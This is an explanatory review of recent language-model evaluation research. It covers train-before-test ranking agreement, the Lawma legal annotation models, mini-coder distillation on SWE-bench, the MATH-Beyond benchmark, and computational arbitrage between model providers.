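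Scores also became easier to predict. A straight line relating MMLU accuracy to the logarithm of compute accounted for 63% of the variation between models before fine-tuning and 95% after fine-tuning on 64,000 questions. A developer could then test an idea on small models and use their scores to estimate how a large one would do.

The paper describes emergence as disappearing gradually with training on the task, but in these data it moved to a smaller scale, and the smallest models still scored no better than guessing. Even so, much of the apparent jump on MMLU came from the format. Models well below the original threshold had already learned something useful for the questions, but it did not improve their scores until they had been trained to answer such questions.

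### Do benchmarks rank models in the same order?

Benchmarks may rank language models differently if the models have had different amounts of preparation for each benchmark. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Guanhua Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested whether equal preparation makes the rankings agree more. Their method, train-before-test, gives every model the same fine-tuning for a benchmark before comparing scores on it.

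A hypothetical example shows how this can reverse a ranking. Three models are tested on a science benchmark and a mathematics benchmark, first as released and then after fine-tuning for each.

| Model | Science, as released | Science, fine-tuned | Maths, as released | Maths, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70 | 72 | 30 | 50 |
| Y | 60 | 76 | 40 | 58 |
| Z | 50 | 80 | 35 | 63 |

The developer of X had already trained it on many science quizzes, so further practice adds only 2 points. Z had been trained on hardly any, so it gains 30 points and moves from last place to first.

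Zhang and colleagues measure agreement between two rankings by Kendall's τ. For every pair of models, one checks whether both benchmarks put the same model ahead. Then

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs,

which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. As released, the models in the example rank X, Y, Z in science and Y, Z, X in mathematics. The benchmarks agree only that Y beats Z, so τ = (1 − 2)/3 = −0.33. After fine-tuning, both rank the models Z, Y, X, and τ is 1.

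X is still the better choice for someone who wants to use a model for science today without further training. Zhang and colleagues accept this, and recommend reporting both kinds of score. They treat a released model's score as a measure of its readiness for use, and its score after fine-tuning as a measure of its "potential". The second matters more to people who plan to adapt a model, as Dominguez-Olmedo did for legal annotation. But Zhang and colleagues also point out that a user's task is never quite the same as a benchmark, and that released models' scores transfer poorly even between benchmarks meant to test the same skill.

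They fine-tuned 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters separately for each of 24 benchmarks, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. The benchmarks covered language, common sense, science, mathematics and medicine. The average τ between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks typically ranked 24% of model pairs in opposite orders before fine-tuning and 12% after it. Agreement between the two mathematics benchmarks rose from 0.55 to 0.84. Putting five worked examples in the prompt, which takes much less computation than fine-tuning, raised the average across all benchmarks only to 0.61.

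These averages may slightly favour the method because the researchers left out five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models, mostly small ones, did not improve with fine-tuning.

The researchers also checked whether fine-tuning had imposed an order that had little to do with the original models. They collected texts written in 2025, after all the models had been released, and measured how well each model predicted them before fine-tuning. Among base models, the resulting ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (τ = 0.78), so the order was largely present beforehand. The agreement was weaker among instruction-tuned models (τ = 0.51), probably because instruction tuning makes models worse at predicting ordinary text.

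After fine-tuning, a single factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, compared with 70% before, and that factor rose with training compute. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) seems to contradict this. It found that 29.5% of pairs of models swapped places between science questions and questions on art and sports, and concluded that "Model capability is not a single scalar." But it tested models as released, and Zhang and colleagues also found plenty of disagreement under that condition. *BenchBrowser* (2026) suggests that rankings may also conflict because benchmarks with the same label measure different things. It does not test equal fine-tuning, and both explanations could be partly right, since some disagreement remained after fine-tuning.

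The average τ of 0.76 also depends heavily on the range of model sizes, because almost any benchmark will rank a model with 14 billion parameters above one with 70 million. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, agreement rose only from 0.19 to 0.28, and among those with 9 to 10 billion, from 0.15 to 0.43. At a τ of 0.28, two benchmarks rank about 36% of model pairs in opposite orders. Zhang and colleagues expected lower agreement among models of similar size, because they differ less in potential. The low agreement is still a serious limitation for users whose hardware restricts them to models of about one size.

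### Cost, access and the choice of practice data

Hardt believes that benchmarks are "fundamentally broken" but can be fixed, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). Equal fine-tuning is one possible fix, but it takes a lot of computation. In the first paper, fine-tuning all the models took about 10,000 hours on H100 chips, while running the benchmarks took about 400. Zhang and colleagues reply that researchers would need fewer benchmarks, since a ranking on one would carry over to others. That answer is reasonable for models of very different sizes but weak for models of similar size, whose rankings still transfer poorly.

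Access is a harder problem, because both studies used models with publicly available weights, and some companies do not make it easy to fine-tune their commercial models. Zhang and colleagues blame the companies for this and argue that wider use of train-before-test would encourage them to allow fine-tuning. It may, but for now the method is little help to a customer choosing between closed models.

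Many newer benchmarks also lack training data, and Zhang and colleagues recommend that future ones include some. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, support the idea of equal preparation but criticise its dependence on such data. They fine-tuned one small mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets, and its accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark varied by over 16% depending on the dataset.

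This shows that a fine-tuned score means little without a description of the practice data. It is less clear that rankings would change as much, because the experiment used only one model, train-before-test gives every model the same data, and the first paper used far more than 1,000 examples.

Wang and Heckel's alternative needs only one question with a known answer. They first train the model on that question by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, to teach it the format. The model then answers each of the benchmark's other questions many times, and further training rewards whichever answer it gives most often. In their test on GSM8K, this took 6.6 times as long as evaluating the model directly, compared with 32 times for ordinary fine-tuning. It also raised the rank correlation between GSM8K and another mathematics benchmark from 0.58 to 0.91.

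Because training on a benchmark's own questions seems risky even without the answers, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half, where the models scored almost as well. But rewarding the most common answer does not suit tasks such as programming, where two correct programs may look different.

Wang and Heckel also applied the method to models fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. According to the developers' papers, variants of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 27 points higher on average than the base model. After equal preparation, the difference almost vanished. Different test settings may explain some of this change, since Wang and Heckel took the earlier scores from other papers. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on the outputs of a stronger model, kept its lead over the base model. Wang and Heckel suggest that such training can improve reasoning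 itself, not only familiarity with the task.

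## Specialised models, coding agents and the market for AI models

People usually fine-tune a model to do a particular job. In empirical legal research, that job is often annotation, which means reading court decisions and recording, for example, who won or whether the court overruled one of its precedents. Research assistants can label a few dozen documents an hour, so projects with many thousands of documents are usually too expensive. Some legal scholars have turned to commercial language models instead. In *Lawma*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Nanda and colleagues (2025) tested whether small specialised models would do the work better.

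The nine authors include computer scientists from the Max Planck institutes in Tübingen and Saarbrücken and four legal scholars: Stefan Bechtold, Christoph Engel, Jens Frankenreiter and Michael Livermore. They used two databases that researchers had already labelled by hand, one covering the US Supreme Court since 1946 and the other covering the federal courts of appeals from 1925 to 1988. They turned the variables in these databases into 260 multiple-choice tasks about the text of a court's opinion, matched 24,916 cases to their opinions, and kept a fifth of the cases for testing. They also removed some examples of the most common answers, so that always choosing the most common answer would score only 40%.

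Their main model, Lawma 8B, is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 59% to 87%. The best commercial model in the comparison, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 78%. A Lawma model with only 135 million parameters scored 77%.

These comparisons are now old and don't show how a general model from late 2026 would do. In the first version, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues released in July 2024, *Lawma* averaged 82% accuracy across tasks and GPT-4, the commercial rival, averaged 62%. The final version, in which *Lawma* led by 9 points, used models released up to early 2025. The two versions average their results differently, so the smaller lead doesn't necessarily mean that general models were catching up.

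The finding about labelled data is probably more useful to legal scholars than the 87% result, because Lawma 8B learned from hundreds of thousands of examples. In a separate experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on one task at a time, with 10 to 1,000 examples. A few hundred, which an assistant could label in a day or two, were usually enough to match or beat Claude on 7 of 10 important tasks. But Claude was expensive to run, so they tested it on only 100 examples per task, and each of its scores has a standard error of up to 5 points.

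The training examples also need to come from the target task. A model trained only on appeals court data improved its accuracy on Supreme Court tasks by up to 18.8 points, but reached only 51.6%, compared with 82.4% for Lawma 8B. Even the specialised models agreed with the human labels less often than two human annotators agree with each other.

### Learning to fix software from a larger model

A legal scholar can label a few hundred decisions, but writing out every step of several hundred thousand software repairs would take far too long. In *mini-coder*, Olmedo (2025) got such examples from a larger model. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation.

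Dominguez-Olmedo used Qwen 3 Coder 30B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, as a coding agent, which runs commands and uses the results to choose its next step. The model produced 400,000 trajectories, each a record of one attempt at a software problem from the SWE-smith dataset. They came to about 5.5 billion tokens, or nearly 14,000 per trajectory. He then fine-tuned two smaller Qwen models, with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, on these trajectories.

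He tested the results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from GitHub, with tests that check whether the agent's changes work. The scores are pass@k, the share of problems a model solves in at least one of k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that fixes a bug 2% of the time therefore has an 87% chance of fixing it at least once in 100 attempts.

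| Model | pass@1 (%) | pass@100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B Instruct (before distillation) | 4.0 | 25.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM 7B | 15.2 | not given |
| mini-coder 1.7B | 18.6 | 50.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.0 | not given |
| mini-coder 4B | 26.8 | 60.2 |
| Qwen 3 Coder 30B (the teacher) | 33.2 | 67.4 |

The 4B model came fairly close to its teacher and roughly matched gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI about 30 times its size. This does not make it as capable in general, because it had just been trained on 400,000 examples of this kind of task. Dominguez-Olmedo's earlier work shows how much such training can raise a score.

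Olmedo made the mini-coder models mainly for other researchers. Open models that were good at this work had about 30 billion parameters or more, and training them further generally took several graphics processors. The mini-coder models fit on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory.

Their high pass@100 matters for reinforcement learning, because a model learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts fail and none is rewarded. With 100 attempts per problem, the original 4B model would solve about a quarter of the problems at least once, and the distilled one would solve 60%. With fewer attempts per problem, both would solve fewer.

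SWE-bench Verified is no longer a good test of the best models. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The improvement from 4.0% to 26.8% is still informative, since it compares the same model on the same benchmark before and after distillation.

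### Does reinforcement learning teach models anything new?

A model's pass@1 can improve because the model learns to solve problems it could not solve before, or because it becomes more reliable on problems it already solved occasionally. With 1,024 attempts, many small open models already solve nearly all questions on popular mathematics benchmarks, so these benchmarks can't show whether a model has learned to solve anything new.

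Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) built *MATH-Beyond*, a benchmark of problems that small models fail even with that many attempts. They started with 53,682 competition problems at high-school level and removed those that a program could not mark reliably. For example, some marking programs read only one number when the right answer is "5 or 13". From the remaining 34,515 problems, they kept those that a 7-billion-parameter model failed 16 times in a row, then took a random sample. To make sure that the recorded answers were right, they kept only problems for which one of two stronger OpenAI models reached the same answer. They also removed any problems that appeared in standard benchmarks, which left 184.

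They gave 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters 1,024 attempts at each problem. The full benchmark consists of the 181 problems that at least one model failed to solve. All 11 base models, which researchers usually start from, failed on 41 of them. GPT-5 rated none of these 41 above 6.5 on a ten-point scale of human difficulty, so they were not the hardest problems for people.

To test a training method, a researcher takes the problems that a base model failed, trains the model, and counts how many it can now solve in 1,024 attempts.

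| Trained model | Method | Problems the base model failed | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 6 (5%) |
| Nemotron 1.5B, version 1 | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 9 (8%) |
| Nemotron 1.5B, version 2 | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 11 (10%) |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | Reinforcement learning | 99 | 21 (21%) |
| Qwen3 4B | Distillation | 112 | 66 (59%) |
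| Qwen3 8B | Distillation | 116 | 77 (66%) |

Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning on small open models mostly refines abilities the models already have. They suggest Skywork did better because its developers encouraged more varied attempts during training. The distilled models had learned from a stronger model's worked solutions, so they didn't have to discover the right approach themselves. This fits Wang and Heckel's finding that a distilled model kept its lead after equal preparation, while most of the gains from reinforcement learning disappeared.

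The comparison between methods is not controlled, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledge, because the models also started from different base models and used different training data. The small gains are also uncertain. A base model that solves a problem once in 2,000 attempts has a 60% chance of failing 1,024 times in a row, and might then succeed in the next 1,024 without any training. Some of the 6 to 11 problems may be of this kind. Running the base model a second time would show how many, and the benchmark's instructions do include testing the base model first.

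### Buying attempts and selling solutions

In March 2026, Dominguez-Olmedo, Schölkopf and Hardt released *Computational Arbitrage in AI Model Markets*, a study of how someone could buy several attempts at a problem from a cheap model and sell the resulting solution. The paper appeared at that year's ICML, according to the University of Tübingen's *ICML Papers 2026* (2026).

Arbitrage usually means buying something in one market and selling it for more in another. Here, the arbitrageur buys answers from the companies that run language models. Each customer has a problem and a maximum price they will pay for a solution that can be checked. The arbitrageur decides which models to try and how often, and charges less than the customer would pay to use a capable model directly. It doesn't have to develop a model, so it avoids the risk of spending heavily on one that nobody wants.

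Suppose a company has 100 bugs to fix (the numbers are invented). An expensive model can fix each bug for $1.00, so the company would pay $100 for all of them. A cheap model costs $0.20 per attempt and fixes half of them on the first try. An arbitrageur offers to fix all 100 for $90. It tries the cheap model first, runs tests to see which fixes work, and sends the remaining bugs to the expensive model.

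| Cheap attempts per bug (at most) | Bugs fixed by the cheap model | Paid to the cheap provider | Paid to the expensive provider | Total cost | Profit at a price of $90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $0 | $100 | $100 | −$10 |
| 1 | 50 | $20 | $50 | $70 | $20 |
| 2 | 65 | $30 | $35 | $65 | $25 |
| 3 | 70 | $37 | $30 | $67 | $23 |

The best plan is to make two attempts with the cheap model, which gives a profit of $25, or 28% of revenue. The second attempt costs $10 and saves $15 on the expensive model. A third would cost $7 but save only $5, because the remaining bugs are harder for the cheap model.

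With one cheap attempt per bug, the arbitrageur makes money if

c + (1 − s)C < P,

where c is the price of a cheap attempt, s the share of problems it solves, C the price of the expensive model and P the arbitrageur's own price per problem. P also has to be below C, or customers would go directly to the expensive model. Both conditions can hold only if c < sC. In the example, the cheap model must fix more than 20% of the bugs. The expensive provider could also defend itself by lowering its price. Below $0.40 per bug, even the first cheap attempt would no longer be worthwhile.

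The paper's main experiment used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek v3.2 on problems from SWE-bench. Simple strategies produced net profit margins of up to 40%, and strategies meant to work across different domains also remained profitable. The version listed by ICLR, also called *Computational Arbitrage in AI Model Markets*, reports the same maximum margin for two Qwen coding models, with 30 billion and 480 billion parameters. The arbitrageur queried the cheaper model repeatedly to undercut the larger one.

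Prices at the time left room for arbitrage. In August 2025, SWE-bench (2025) reported that GPT-5 mini scored only 5 points below GPT-5 and cost $18 to run on the benchmark, or less than 4 cents per problem. SWE-bench (2025) also tried switching between two models on the same problem. When one model was much better than the other, both the score and the cost ended up in between. An arbitrageur does better than this kind of switching because it checks the cheaper model's answer and pays for the more expensive model only when that answer is wrong.

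The business therefore depends on reliable checks. SWE-bench supplies tests for each problem, but a company that reports a bug often has no test to show that it has been fixed. If the arbitrageur's check accepts a bad fix, the customer pays for something that doesn't work, and if it rejects a good one, the arbitrageur pays for an unnecessary further attempt. OpenAI's audit found that even SWE-bench Verified has tests that reject good fixes. The 40% margin is also a maximum from a benchmark, with no real customers, and margins would probably be lower for work that is harder to check.

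### Distillation and competition

An arbitrageur can also train its own cheap model on the outputs of an expensive one. In the example, suppose this distilled model costs $0.05 per attempt to run and fixes 60 bugs on the first try. The arbitrageur spends $5 on its own model and $40 on the expensive one, so its costs fall to $45, not counting training. The expensive model's provider earns $40 from a customer who would otherwise pay it $100, although it also earned something when the arbitrageur bought the outputs for training.

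Dominguez-Olmedo, Schölkopf and Hardt found that distillation creates strong opportunities for arbitrage, possibly reducing the teacher model's revenue. In the Qwen version, this was true even when providers restricted access to their cheaper models, presumably because an arbitrageur with its own small model doesn't need to buy cheap attempts. The arbitrageur may face legal risk, however, because the major developers' terms of service forbid customers to use outputs to train competing models.

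*What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* analyses the same conflict mathematically, with one developer and one competitor that buys the developer's outputs, trains a model on them and sells access to it. Distillation can benefit users, because the competitor offers a better model than it could otherwise make, but can reduce the developer's profits. If the developer can detect distillation reliably, a large enough penalty stops it. Users may then be worse off, because the developer can charge monopoly prices. When detection is unreliable, the developer can distil its own model and sell a cheaper version to compete.

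This last defence looks less attractive once arbitrageurs are in the market. The mathematical model assumes that each user subscribes to a single AI model rather than combining several. In practice, if a developer sold a cheap version of its best model, arbitrageurs could buy it too.

Competition between arbitrageurs would give the customer most of the savings in the original example. A second firm could offer to fix the 100 bugs for $80, and further offers would push the price towards the cost of $65. The paper finds that competing arbitrageurs lower prices for consumers and reduce the marginal revenue of model providers.

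The paper argues that arbitrage helps small providers enter the market, because they can earn money before their models are good enough to compete directly. A company that needs all its bugs fixed would not choose a model that fixes only half of them, but the arbitrageur pays that model's provider $30. The paper also finds that arbitrage makes the market less segmented, meaning less divided between models for different groups of customers. The effect on the development of new models is harder to predict. The leading developer in the example loses most of its revenue from this customer, and that revenue might have paid for a better model.

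An auction could remove some of the same inefficiency without an arbitrageur. Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez (2026) note in *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* that providers usually charge a fixed price per token, whatever the task. They propose a platform on which providers bid for each query. The lowest bidder that meets a quality standard wins but is paid the second-lowest bid, so it gains nothing by overstating its costs. The platform learns each provider's quality as it sends out queries. Users would get the competitive price directly, although someone would still have to run the platform and measure quality.

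### Coding models trained on old text

In May 2026 Olmedo released two coding models based on talkie, a 13-billion-parameter language model. One started from a version trained only on text from before 1931, and the other from a version trained on web text. He fine-tuned both in the same way on the same 100,000 SWE-smith trajectories. According to the model card *talkie-1930-coder*, published under his account name, ricdomolm, the model trained on old text solved 4.48% of 446 SWE-bench Verified problems (about 20), and the one trained on web text solved 5.75% (about 26).

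The card gives the scores as 4.48% ± 0.69 over five runs and 5.75% ± 1.04 over three. The model solved 23, 18, 20, 23 and 16 problems in the five runs, which shows that 0.69 is the standard deviation, the typical difference between one run and the average. The standard error of the average is 0.69/√5 = 0.31 points. If 1.04 is also a standard deviation, the standard error for the web model is 1.04/√3 = 0.60 points. The gap of 1.27 points then has a standard error of √(0.31² + 0.60²), or about 0.68.

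With so few runs, a 95% confidence interval for the gap extends from roughly −1 to 3.5 points. The results don't establish that web text helped, though it may have. They also don't show that the two kinds of text are equally useful, because the interval includes a gap of 3 points, which would be large for models that score about 5%. The interval covers only the variation between repeated runs of two finished models on the same problems. Training the models again or choosing other problems could also change the gap.

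Both models did much worse than mini-coder 1.7B, which scored 18.6% on the full benchmark with about an eighth of the parameters. Training on old text can't be the main reason, because the web version did badly too. Mini-coder was trained on four times as many trajectories and had a different base model, and it is unclear from the scores which difference mattered more. Text from before 1931 contains no computer code, so the model trained on it must have learned to program from the trajectories alone, unless later material got into its training data.
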